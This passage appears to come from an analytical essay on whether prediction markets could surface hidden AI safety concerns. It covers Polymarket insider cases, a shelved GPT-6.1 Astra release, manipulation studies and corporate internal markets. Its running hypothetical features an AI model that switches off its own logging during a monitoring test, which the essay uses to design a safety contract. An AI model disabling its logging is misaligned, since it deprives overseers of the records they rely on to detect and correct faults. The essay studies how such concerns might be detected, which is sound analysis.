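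Vague contract wording can cause problems for insiders as well as researchers. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines a contract on whether American forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. The price opened at 25 cents and had reached 33.5 cents just before news of a special operation there on 3 April, giving a leakage score of 0.113. Traders then doubted that the operation counted, and the price fell almost to zero by 8 April. The contract paid out in full the next day.

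Someone who knew about the operation in advance would also have needed to predict how the contract's judges would interpret "enter". A contract that pays if a developer withdraws a model "for safety reasons" could lead to the same kind of dispute, because the company might call the withdrawal routine maintenance or restrict the model without withdrawing it.

### Whether outsiders could tell at the time

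Most of these methods work only in hindsight. While a contract is still open, outsiders can see only that several new accounts are betting a lot on an unlikely outcome at the same time.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 Polymarket wallets that had bet on long shots and classed 556 of them as potential insiders. It also identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. The report raises the possibility that speculators can spot insider bets quickly and act on them, and warns that armies and intelligence agencies could do the same.

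In the best test so far, prediction markets often failed to anticipate unscheduled events. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, used all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026. They identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened, such as military strikes, and found the first public report of each. One day before that report, the price was at or above 50% for only 56% of the events. By comparison, prices correctly predicted all 51 central bank interest-rate decisions, which were scheduled in advance.

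These results look much worse than Polymarket's claim to be 90.4% accurate a month before its contracts settle. The difference arises because about 74% of its yes-or-no contracts settle as "no", so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right 74% of the time without ever giving a warning. For early warning, the share of actual events that prices predicted is a more useful measure.

A 50% threshold is high, though. A rise from 5% to 28% in a contract on a severe AI incident, as in the example of the engineer's trades, would count as a miss under Fan and colleagues' test. A regulator might reasonably start asking questions long before the price reached 50%.

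Fan and colleagues also separated what prices reveal about whether an event will happen from what they reveal about when. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and the year-end contract cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike that year was likely, but that if one came by the end of the year, there was only about a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) it would come within the week.

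Across 282 such sets of contracts, only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. Some people evidently knew the timing, though. Six new accounts reportedly made about $1.2 million on the Iran strike, mostly on the 28 February contract, from bets placed only hours beforehand. A small group of large accounts also earned most of the profits from betting on dates. But Fan and colleagues found no group of accounts whose trades, added to the current price, helped predict an event within days.

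This evidence comes from wars. Fewer people may be trying to guess a company's secret, so thirteen new wallets betting on a browser launch might stand out more than thirteen betting on Iran. Still, an outsider who watches for suspicious wallets to detect a worried engineer would be relying on a method that failed its largest test.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra offers a direct test, because people inside the company knew about a safety problem before the public did. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model. If there was a contract on the release, staff who knew the test results earlier could have bet against it.

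Polymarket opened the market *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) on 4 September, 24 days before the news. A copy of the page from around then shows a 29% chance of release by 31 October and a 74% chance by the end of the year. Only $1 had been traded, all of it on the December contract, so the October figure came from offers that nobody had yet accepted. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), an earlier contract on the release of GPT-6 Astra, had drawn $161,418 in trades by about the middle of August.

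We found no record of the GPT-6.1 contract's prices later in September, so we don't know whether they fell before the news. Any trades would be on the public blockchain, where a researcher could still look for them.

A fall in the October price could easily be misread as a sign of a leak. If the chance of a release had been the same every day, a price of 29% on 4 September would have fallen to about 18% by 28 September because 24 of the 57 days had passed. The price would have had to fall well below that to suggest a leak, and the evidence would be stronger if it fell in sudden steps on orders from accounts with no history.

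The contract was a poor way to bet on safety in any case. It paid out if OpenAI released any Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher, and the reason for any delay did not affect the payout. An employee who knew that GPT-6.1 had failed its tests would have had good reason to bet against a release by the end of October, but could have lost money making the same bet on the December contract, because a release of GPT-6.2 by then would also count.

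Even if the price had fallen at exactly the right time, the public couldn't have learned from it why the model was late. Suppose traders initially see a 70% chance of an on-time release, a 25% chance of an ordinary delay and a 5% chance of a delay for safety reasons. An insider then sells until the price of an on-time release drops to 40%. Without other information, outsiders should double their estimates for both kinds of delay, to 50% and 10%. They would now expect a delay, but they should still think an ordinary cause, such as a chip shortage, a software bug or a change of marketing plans, is five times as likely as a safety problem.

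The prices for GPT-6 Astra were just as hard to interpret. In the first half of August, the Polymarket page showed a 40% chance of release by 15 September. By the time of 商傳媒's report, that had risen to 59%, while the chance of release by the end of September had slipped. Traders had apparently become less sure that the model would come out by the end of September, but more confident that a September release would come early in the month. The prices don't show whether traders thought the model had become safer.

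The problem with GPT-6.1 was also easier for a market to reveal than a hidden concern would be, because OpenAI acted on its test results and a bet on delay would have paid off by the end of October. In the opening example, the release is going ahead despite the flaw, so an engineer trying to profit from a release-date contract would bet on an on-time release.

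## Thin trading and manipulation

The contract on GPT-6.1 Astra had only $1 in trading volume around the time it opened. A contract on whether a model switches off its own logging would probably attract even fewer traders. When hardly anyone trades, an insider has almost nobody to bet against, and someone who wants to mislead the public can cheaply distort the price.

### Why nobody may take the other side

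Most prediction-market contracts attract little money. Of the 17,425 settled Polymarket markets on corporate disclosures in Nechepurenko's data, only 1,711 (9.8%) reached $50,000 in trading volume. The figure was 9.0% for military and geopolitical markets, 8.5% for regulatory decisions and 12.0% for everything else, so markets on company news aren't unusually thin.

Hanson (2003) gives two reasons in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* why trading concentrates on a few popular questions. Traders have to choose the same contract at about the same time, and leaving an offer open for days is risky because the first person to hear some news can accept it at the old price. In Hanson's extreme case, one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing. An ordinary market can't get that person's information at all, and the engineer with the test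 logs is in nearly the same position.

The no-trade theorem, which the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982, underlies this case. It shows that private information alone can't lead people to trade if they are rational, start with the same beliefs, and have already insured themselves against the risks they want to avoid. Whatever one person wins on a bet, someone else loses, so each has a reason to refuse a bet that a stranger is eager to make.

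Suppose outsiders put the chance of a severe incident at 5%, and the engineer offers to buy "yes" contracts at 30 cents. Suppose also that an insider would always make this offer if an incident was coming, and a gambler would make it one time in ten if none was coming. By Bayes' rule, the offer should raise outsiders' estimate to about 34%, so selling at 30 cents, which would be profitable at 5%, would lose money on average. Offering 40 cents may only make people more suspicious. If a gambler would pay that much one time in fifty, the estimate rises to about 72%.

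Hanson suggests that some people bet against strangers because they are irrational, and others because they want to show off their expertise. He doubts that new markets could attract much more of this betting without taking it from existing ones.

Betting prices can become less accurate when some gamblers leave the market. The Queen's Club tennis tournament takes place in London every June, and in even-numbered years it clashes with a major soccer tournament. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) compares more than 13 million betting prices from 271 matches between 2008 and 2013. In the soccer years, bets before matches were about 18% less frequent, and prices were significantly worse at predicting the winner. The players' rankings were similar in both sets of years, so the missing bettors are the likely cause. The study doesn't show whether the bettors who left were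 well informed or were careless gamblers whose losses reward the well informed.

Even a busy market can't reflect all the available information. In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices did, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would have nothing to reflect. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to cover the cost of research. For example, an outside security firm wouldn't spend $20,000 on tests to find the flaw in the engineer's model if it could win at most $500 on the contract.

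### Paying for someone to trade with

A sponsor can partly solve the problem of thin trading by funding an automated market maker. Hanson's market scoring rule, which Abramowicz and Henderson recommend for markets inside companies, always provides a price, so the engineer can trade even if nobody else does. A regulator or a charity could fund a market that uses this rule on a public question.

In the logarithmic version, the market maker keeps a running total:

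total = *b* × ln(e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*))

*Y* and *N* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts the market maker has sold. A trader pays the difference between the total after the trade and the total before it. The price of "yes" is e^(*Y*/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets, so it rises as people buy "yes". *b* again sets the size of the stakes.

With *b* at $10,000 and an opening price of 50%, the sponsor can lose at most $10,000 × ln 2, or $6,931, however many people trade. Suppose traders have since brought the price down to 5%, and the engineer raises it to 20%. The engineer has to buy about 15,600 contracts for a total of $1,719, or about 11 cents each. The engineer makes a profit of $13,863 if the incident happens and loses the $1,719 if it doesn't.

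The $6,931 limit on the sponsor's loss assumes that the market opens at 50%. If the event is unlikely, opening there lets the first traders earn up to $6,419 for moving the price to 5%, an estimate the sponsor could have made without them. Hanson advises sponsors to open at their own best estimate. If that is 5%, the sponsor's maximum loss rises to $29,957, which it would pay if traders pushed the price close to 100% and the incident happened. But if 5% is a fair estimate, the sponsor's expected loss is at most $1,985.

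This design seems to help when few people trade. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report a randomized comparison, with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets that used Hanson's rule forecast more accurately than markets where people traded directly with each other, especially on questions with few traders. In a separate comparison, small groups of forecasters with excellent records forecast more accurately than crowds about three times as large. A safety market might therefore need only a few of the right people, which fits the finding that about 3% of Polymarket's accounts do most of its price discovery.

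But the forecasters in that study answered geopolitical questions that anyone could research, and none of them risked a job by taking part. An engineer who puts the chance of an incident at 20% can expect to earn only about $1,400 from the trade described above.

### What a false price costs

The same figures show how little money someone would need to mislead the public. Suppose the engineer has raised the price to 20%, which is the true chance, and the developer wants it back at 5% before reporters notice. A short seller might instead want the price far above 20%.

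| Trade, with *b* at $10,000 | If the incident happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer raises the price from 5% to 20% | gains $13,863 | loses $1,719 |
| Developer lowers it from 20% to 5% | loses $13,863 | gains $1,719 |
| Short seller raises it from 5% to 50% | gains $23,026 | loses $6,419 |

The developer would lose about $1,400 on average each time it pushed the price back down, and the engineer could expect to gain as much by raising the price again. After 100 rounds, the developer would have an expected loss of about $140,000 and would owe nearly $1.4 million if the incident happened. It might accept those terms if releasing the model on time was worth $50 million. The engineer would have had to put up about $172,000, and would probably run out of money or give up long before the developer did.

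Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from an honest correction. If the engineer had misread the logs and the true chance was 1%, the developer would earn about $1,560 on average from the same trade. And if the contract depends on the developer's own decision, such as whether to withdraw the model, the developer can bet against a withdrawal and then keep the model on sale.

Raising the prediction market price from 5% to 50% costs a short seller at most $6,419. If they have bet $10 million against the developer's shares, a fall of less than 0.1% in the share price would cover that. A rival developer might also consider it a cheap way to frighten customers.

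### Whether other traders correct it

Somebody may have tried to get press coverage this way during the 2004 American presidential election. On 15 October, a single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price on TradeSports, an online prediction market, fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) found no statistically significant effect five minutes after the attack began. An attack the previous month lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped. Neither attack distorted the forecast for long, but the October one received wide press coverage and cost only about $20,000, at a time when a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal cost $200,000.

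Rhode and Strumpf found similar results in New York's old election betting markets, where newspapers reported 19 accusations of outright manipulation in their sample from 1880 to 1944. In presidential races, the odds moved by about 3.5 points on the day of the alleged attempt and returned to their earlier range within two days. When the researchers included races for governor and mayor, the effects of attempts to help Democrats lasted longer, which suggests manipulation worked better in local races.

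In 2000, one of the two researchers also tried to manipulate prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. He made 11 planned trades on its presidential contracts, using a digit of the Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those contracts. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the false prices the best chance of lasting. The trades moved prices by about 4% in the first half hour, but half of that effect had gone within two hours and all of it within twelve.

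In theory, manipulation can make prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds to Kyle's model a trader who wants the price to be close to a private target. Other traders correct for the bias they expect from the manipulator, so that bias doesn't affect prices. The part they can't predict works like random trading, and in Kyle's original model, extra random trading leaves the price just as informative as before. But if people can choose whether to become informed, they have more reason to do so, because the manipulator's losses help cover the cost of research, which is the sticking point in Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox.

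The argument in Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* assumes that almost anyone can trade and that people know powerful interests want to distort the price. Outsiders might well guess that a developer wants a low price on a safety contract. But they can't buy the engineer's test logs, and the developer may forbid people who have seen them from trading.

Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter (2006) rewarded some traders for distorting the price. The other traders changed which offers they would accept, and prices stayed as accurate as they were without manipulators. But in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could make it useless as a forecast and mislead people who relied on it. A developer with a valuable release to protect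 seems more like these manipulators than like the traders in the 2006 experiment, who could earn only a small bonus.

The largest field experiment also found that manipulation had lasting effects on prices. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone in each of 817 markets on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

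Manifold's users traded a site currency that they could turn into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of it, or about $2, so that much was enough to distort a published probability for two months. They later repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, making 4-point moves that cost $15.72 on average. The distortion seemed to fade faster, perhaps because these markets were busier, but some of it remained after six days.

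Prices recovered more in markets with more traders. Within a week, they had reversed 33% of the change in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. They had reversed 47% in markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders without an independent estimate treat the price as information, so a false price can persuade them.

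That probably explains much of the disagreement with Rhode and Strumpf. People who saw Bush's price drop by 44 points could check the polls and the news and find no reason for it. A 5-point change on an obscure question looks plausible, and traders may have nothing to check it against. A contract on a hidden safety concern would be more like the obscure Manifold markets than like a presidential election. A developer could also trade repeatedly, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market. An honest engineer might benefit too, since even a small purchase could affect the price for weeks, but outsiders couldn't tell that purchase from a short seller's.

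A developer may be able to undermine a market warning without trading. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion of manipulation also led managers to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating prices. A company could exploit this distrust by blaming a genuine warning on short sellers.

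### Fake trades and disputed wording

Some of a contract's trading volume may be fake, which matters because people might trust a price more when volume is high. In a wash trade, one person, or several working together, buys and sells the same contracts, which adds to the volume without changing anyone's position. Fan and colleagues studied a set of Polymarket markets and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded as wash trades. They looked for accounts that tend to close out their positions and that trade with similar accounts. Some genuine short-term traders may fit that description, so the figure is an estimate.

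Wash trades needn't be spread evenly across contracts. Removing 13.8% of a contract's reported $60,000 in trading would leave about $52,000 and hardly matter, but on an obscure contract a few accounts could produce most of the volume. Wash trades may do more to inflate confidence in a price than to change the price. Rhode and Strumpf found that in the old New York markets, accusations of phantom bets and bluffs had little or no connection with movements in the odds.

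Traders also need to know what would make a contract pay. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, anyone may dispute it, and holders of a crypto token called UMA settle disputes by vote. Its decisions are usually predictable when a single news report can settle the question. Fan and colleagues studied 208 events and found that the date of the first report implied the same outcome as Polymarket's decision for 98% of the related contracts. A contract on "a severe safety incident" would be harder to settle, because the voters probably wouldn't see the developer's logs.

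Even when the wording is clear, traders may misread it. In 2000, one of the Iowa contracts paid out if a candidate won the most votes, whether or not that candidate became president. When television networks announced on election night that Bush had won the presidency, the price of his contract rose to nearly $1, although prices for a companion contract on vote shares already implied that he was slightly behind. The error wasn't corrected until the next day, and his winner contract ended up worthless.

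### Why a low price is weak evidence of safety

Many of the worst AI accidents are also unlikely, and prices often measure small chances poorly. In the New York markets, candidates whose odds implied less than a 30% chance of winning almost always lost, so bettors had paid too much to back them.

Traders may have little reason to correct such prices. Suppose a contract on a catastrophe within a year costs 5 cents, but the true chance is 1%. Someone who buys "no" for 95 cents gets back 99 cents on average, a return of about 4.2%. Unless the platform also pays interest, government bonds paying 5% would be a better investment, so the price stays at 5 cents. Now suppose a newly discovered flaw raises the true chance to 4%. Buying "yes" at 5 cents would still lose money on average, so the price needn't move even though the danger has quadrupled.

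A subsidized market maker would let an engineer correct the price, but it would pay very little for news about rare events. With *b* at $10,000, an engineer who correctly raises the estimate from 0.1% to 1% can expect to earn about $140. Correctly raising it from 5% to 20% has an expected profit ten times as large, even though the estimate increases fourfold rather than tenfold.

A low price may also mean that nobody with relevant knowledge has traded. If a sponsor opens a market at 5% and no one trades, the price is still the sponsor's guess. Prices in popular markets can also be too low. A week before the American strike on Iran, 10 of the 18 open contracts that would pay out because of it were priced below 50%.

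A low price should reassure people more if a real flaw would have been likely to raise it. Suppose the public thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and that without a flaw the price would stay low 97% of the time. In a busy market where insiders could trade freely, a flaw might raise the price 80% of the time, so a low price should reduce the public's estimate to about 1%. In a thin market, a flaw might raise the price only 10% of the time, so the estimate should fall only to about 4.7%. Even this small drop assumes that the developer hasn't been paying to keep the price low.

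## Prediction markets run inside companies

A developer that opens a prediction market to its own staff can invite the few people who have seen the test logs, give them money to bet with and pay for a market maker. Thin trading is then less of an obstacle than in a public market. But managers may not learn anything from the price that they don't already hear in meetings. Since the 1990s, companies have been testing whether they do, mostly with markets on sales figures and deadlines.

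### Markets against official forecasts

Hewlett-Packard ran some of the earliest trials. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 week-long markets the company ran between 1996 and 1999, nearly all on a product's sales in a coming month. Between 7 and 26 people, mostly from marketing and finance, traded in each market at lunchtime and in the evening. Each contract covered a range of sales, such as 101 to 200 units, and paid $1 if the actual figure fell in that range. Hewlett-Packard gave everyone some contracts and cash to start with. It also brought in about five researchers who knew little about the products, so that the others would have someone to trade with.

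The company had an official forecast for eight of the 12 questions, and the market was closer on six of them, though often by a tiny margin. For one product, both forecasts were about 32% too low. Averaged over the eight questions, the market missed by about 20% and the official forecast by about 22%. The prices correctly showed all eight times whether sales would be above or below the official figure, which is more encouraging for early warning. Chen and Plott point out that managers also used that figure to set quotas and pay, so it may not have been anyone's best guess. An AI developer's release date could likewise be a target rather than a best guess.

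Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, trace research on these markets to Gerhard Ortner's 1998 study of project deadlines at Siemens. They study three much larger trials, at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes chemicals, paper and other basic materials.

| Company | Traders | Reward | Main questions | Reduction in typical error, compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
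| Google, 2005–2007 | 1,465; open to all staff | raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | company goals and deadlines | 15% (demand for products) |
| Ford, 2010 | 902; from relevant departments | raffle for $100 gift certificates | weekly car sales, appeal of new features | 14% (sales) |
| Koch, 2008–2013 | 57; by invitation | public recognition | commodity prices, economic statistics, politics | 4–5% (economic statistics) |

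Ford's result is the most impressive, because its experts' forecasts guided car production, but it rests on 13 weeks of sales and could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the "experts" were the people who chose the contracts' ranges, perhaps without much effort. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports a similarly modest result from a later trial at Intel, where the staff's betting was more accurate than the official sales forecast 59% of the time.

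Internal markets tend to beat official company forecasts, usually by a small margin. They are good at forecasting sales because many employees each know something relevant, and a market combines what they know. But only one or two people may know about a safety flaw, so a market may be less likely to reveal it.

### Optimism close to the project

Prices in Google's internal markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. After allowing for other biases, Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that contracts on finishing on time cost about 24 cents more than they were worth. By that estimate, a project whose contract cost 70 cents had a less than even chance of finishing on time. Markets on demand and product quality showed no statistically significant optimism.

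The overall bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. Experienced traders bet against it, and people who kept losing tended to drop out. Ford's staff also overestimated how much focus groups would like new features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, but those markets ended too soon to show whether they would improve. A new safety market would have the same problem, since its first few contracts might be the ones that matter.

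In Google's markets, people working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They tended to bet on good news and made no reliable profit. Cowgill and Zitzewitz can't tell whether these traders were overconfident or wanted their project to look good. Experienced programmers at headquarters who were less involved bet against them and made money, which made prices more accurate.

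A market on a confidential model might exclude the kind of detached colleagues who corrected Google's prices, because they haven't been cleared to see the test results. The project's own team would still be allowed to trade, so one worried engineer would be betting against many hopeful teammates, with no detached traders to correct the price.

Employees' moods and seating also affected prices. When Google's shares rose by 2%, the prices of contracts on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points the next day, although nothing about the projects had changed. If an AI developer's share price is volatile, the prices of its safety contracts might move with it. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier analysis of the same markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. Ten purchases by people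 who sit together may therefore reflect a single shared opinion.

### Markets compared with meetings

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everyone in a group knows point to one answer, but the facts that members hold separately would point to another if the group pooled them. Suppose everyone at a release meeting knows that the model passed its standard tests. One engineer has seen it switch off its logging, another knows that customers keep no backup log, and a third knows that a large customer will let the model change files without approval. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so the meeting may never put the three facts together.

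Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020), in *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions*, compared groups with markets. As Ober (2020) describes it in *Trust the Power of Markets*, college students chose a candidate for a management job, either face to face or through an online market. The researchers gave some participants conflicting financial interests. Markets did better than groups when interests conflicted, but worse when everyone wanted the same thing. Participants trusted groups more in either case. In a further study of experienced forecasters, those who had used markets more also trusted them more.

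The people in an AI developer's release meeting are probably a conflicted group. In the earlier example, postponing a release lowered the share price by 3%, which would cost an employee with $1 million of shares $30,000. That employee has a reason to steer the discussion toward release. They could also place optimistic bets in a prediction market, but colleagues could profit by betting against them. A meeting is likely to work better than a market among safety engineers who all want to find the flaw.

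A market can also miss a danger that becomes apparent only when separate facts are combined. If three engineers each know one fact and think it raises the risk from 5% to 6%, none of them will buy much, even if the three facts together imply a risk of 40%. They have to talk to each other to find that out.

### Google's two markets

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that Google's first market closed because the market's founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. The blog also quotes Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, as saying that the questions managers most wanted to ask, such as whether a planned acquisition would go through, were so sensitive that everyone who saw the price would have become an insider. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that Google decided against markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

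Dan Schwarz, who also wrote the Asterisk essay on prediction markets, helped start the second one in 2020, during the pandemic. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions by the end of 2021. Traders used play money and competed for places on a leaderboard, and successful forecasters could place larger bets. Anyone could propose a question, which moderators checked and reworded. Schwarz and Taylor judged the prices on the first 200 yes-or-no questions "fairly accurate".

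Google's internal market seems to have had little influence despite its accuracy. Google employees told Astral Codex Ten that they saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to the prices when making decisions. The most popular use was working out when staff would have to return to the office.

Google, which develops the Gemini AI models, has run an internal prediction market. Schwarz and Taylor mention questions about COVID, engineering milestones and technology trends, but none about whether a Gemini model was safe to release.

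### A contract on the engineer's concern

The engineer could use a contract that might pay $1 if the model switches off its logging in more than 10 of 1,000 runs of a named monitoring test. The contract would have to specify the version of the model, such as the one saved on 1 October, and a deadline for the result. If nobody runs the test by then, traders get their money back. Managers could therefore easily void an awkward contract by cancelling the test, so the board should hear about any cancellation.

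The contract's price is less informative when the true fault rate is close to the threshold. The engineer saw the fault in 40 of 1,000 runs. If that is the true rate, a repeat of the test is almost certain to find more than 10 cases. If the true rate is 5 in 1,000, the chance is only about 1%. In either case, traders who know roughly how often the fault occurs can be confident of the outcome. But if the true rate is exactly 10 in 1,000, the contract would pay about 42% of the time, and a price near 42 cents would reflect luck in the test more than disagreement about the model.

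If a test is quick and cheap, the company should run it without setting up a market. A market is more useful when each test takes weeks and there are too many to run before release, because the company can use the prices to decide which to run first. Ford had a similar reason for its features markets. Focus groups are small and expensive, so Ford combined their verdicts with its staff's predictions of those verdicts.

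The company should open the market to people who have seen the model's test results, and to some experienced engineers from other teams to counter the optimism that Google found. It should exclude anyone who could alter the result of the test that settles the market. A separate audit team or an outside evaluator should run that test and judge the outcome from the logs, since a product manager who wants the launch to go ahead might find reasons to discount the failures.

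Traders have to see the price to trade. The chief executive and the board's safety committee should get it directly, without a manager's summary. At a company with listed shares, each extra viewer makes Varian's problem worse, so it would be a mistake to show the price to all staff, as Google did on its internal home page.

Companies also need to design the rewards carefully. Google turned winnings into raffle tickets, so doubling your winnings doubled your chance of a prize. Cowgill and Zitzewitz explain that a single prize for the best trader would make cheap, unlikely contracts too attractive. Someone in tenth place has little to lose by betting everything on a 5-cent contract. A contract on a severe incident is likely to be cheap, so the company would get false alarms from people trying to win the prize.

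Anonymity is hard to arrange in a small team. Hewlett-Packard identified its traders by number instead of name, but everyone could see which number had made each offer and follow it all week. If three people see a failed test on Tuesday and the price of a related contract jumps on Wednesday, their manager will suspect one of the three. A leaderboard could also reveal which of them made the trade.

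An outside operator could collect bets privately all week and publish one combined price on Friday. The warning would then arrive up to a week late, which is acceptable if the release is six weeks away. A company could also make the final estimate without trading. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001) measured how each person in a small group felt about risk, then used a formula to combine their predictions. In the experiments, the combined prediction beat both the market and the best individual by a wide margin.

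Internal prediction markets don't always need to keep bets secret. Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* describes a market at the software company Xanadu where 18 people traded through a paper market maker on the common-room wall, with everyone's bets on display. But they were betting on cold fusion, which nobody at Xanadu would have been in trouble for doubting.

### When a warning prevents the incident

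If managers act on a warning, they may prevent the event, and the people who gave the warning then lose their bets. Something like this happened at Google. For six quarters in a row, the company failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and staff bet heavily against its success. An executive responded to the betting at a company meeting and announced changes to the plan. Google met the goal that quarter. Anyone who had bet on a seventh failure would have lost money, even though their warning was justified and helped to fix the problem.

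The effect can also stop the price from showing how large the risk is. Suppose a contract pays $1 if there is a severe incident within 90 days. The chance is 30% if the flaw stays and 2% if the company fixes it, and everyone knows that managers will order a fix if the price goes above 20 cents. Nobody should pay 25 cents, because the fix would cut the contract's value to 2 cents. But at 15 cents there would be no fix and the contract would be worth 30 cents, so traders should buy. No price is stable, and it would probably hover around 20 cents. It would do the same if the unfixed risk were 60%, so managers couldn't tell a 30% risk from a 60% risk.

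A conditional contract removes this circularity because it counts only if the company releases the current version of the model. If managers fix the flaw first, the contract is cancelled and everyone gets a refund. An engineer who believes the unfixed model has a 30% chance of causing an incident can then pay up to 30 cents without expecting to lose money, however likely a fix is. Expected profit still shrinks as cancellation becomes more likely, so the company may need to offer larger stakes.

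The price of a conditional contract can still mislead if managers will know more on the day of the decision than traders know now. Suppose traders see a 30% chance that the model has a serious flaw. With the flaw, the chance of an incident is 50%; without it, 2%. If the company released the model regardless, the risk would be about 16%:

0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 2% = 16.4%

But managers plan to run one more test first. Traders expect them to release a sound model 90% of the time and a flawed one only 20% of the time. A release would therefore lower traders' estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 9%. The contract counts only if the model is released, so its fair price is about 6 cents. Managers who see that price might decide the model is safe enough to skip the last test, but the risk would then be 16%.

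The price can also overstate the risk of a careful release. If a developer usually holds its models back but rushes one out when a competitor is about to launch, the price will reflect the risk of a rushed release.

The company can reduce this bias by showing traders everything the decision-makers have, closing the market and deciding straight afterwards. In principle, it could remove the bias by deciding a few cases by lottery and voiding the contracts on the rest. But if the lottery decided 5% of cases, a trader's expected profit of 25 cents would fall to just over 1 cent. And no responsible developer would use a lottery to decide whether to release a model that might be dangerous. The company could instead randomize a lower-stakes choice, such as whether 100 or 10,000 customers get the model first, if both options were acceptable.

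The contract on a monitoring test avoids most of these difficulties, because a developer can keep a copy of the flawed model and test it after fixing the version it means to sell. The engineer can then raise the alarm, see the flaw fixed and still collect on the bet. Settling a bet on Thiokol's O-rings the same way would have required launching the shuttle despite the known flaw. But a laboratory test can't show what the flawed model would have done on customers' machines.

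### Why managers decline

In August 2004, a manager at Microsoft asked Todd Proebsting, a researcher there, to find out when a team would finish some internal testing software that was due in November. Cherry's *Bet on It!* (2007) says Proebsting gave developers, colleagues and the software's future users $50 each to bet on six possible launch dates. By the usual account, the price of a bet on an on-time launch collapsed soon after trading opened. Keyrock's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2026) says a Microsoft market indicated that a software project was doomed weeks before management acknowledged it.

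This is only an anecdote, and Keyrock isn't a careful source. It says Hewlett-Packard's markets had 20 to 25% less error than the official forecasts, but Chen and Plott's figures imply about 10%.

Henry Berg, who worked on Microsoft's markets, gives better evidence in the slides of his talk *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007). He calls the markets on project schedules "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so", though he concedes that there was too little data to score them properly. Staff enjoyed taking part, but none of the groups that tried a market made it part of their regular business. Some managers felt that the prices undermined them, and Microsoft closed one market before its scheduled end.

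Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it had forecast problems with a project, apparently in response to the forecast. They say one of those projects became a high-profile debacle, but that they can't name it.

Embarrassment is part of the explanation. Without a market, a manager can keep describing a project as promising until customers reject it. A market price implying a 15% chance of success gives everyone a reason to ask questions months earlier. *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (Hanson, 2007) cites research suggesting that bosses prefer software managers who promise early completion, because such promises make the managers look able. Hanson suggests that managers also want some room to fudge their forecasts. Managers may already know about the problem, though, in which case a market would mainly spread the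 bad news among the staff.

Managers also fear losing control. Berg says that good project managers are reluctant to see a schedule as outside their control, and that the whole team sees a falling price before the managers have a plan. Managers also worry that bets could come true because people believe them, as when a team stops working late because the market price suggests it will miss the deadline. In Overcoming Bias' *Grounded Visionaries*, a software billionaire objects that people with an unusual vision shouldn't have to answer to the conventional wisdom of a crowd. That objection is fair for a new product, but a visionary's confidence is much less relevant to whether a model turns off its logging.

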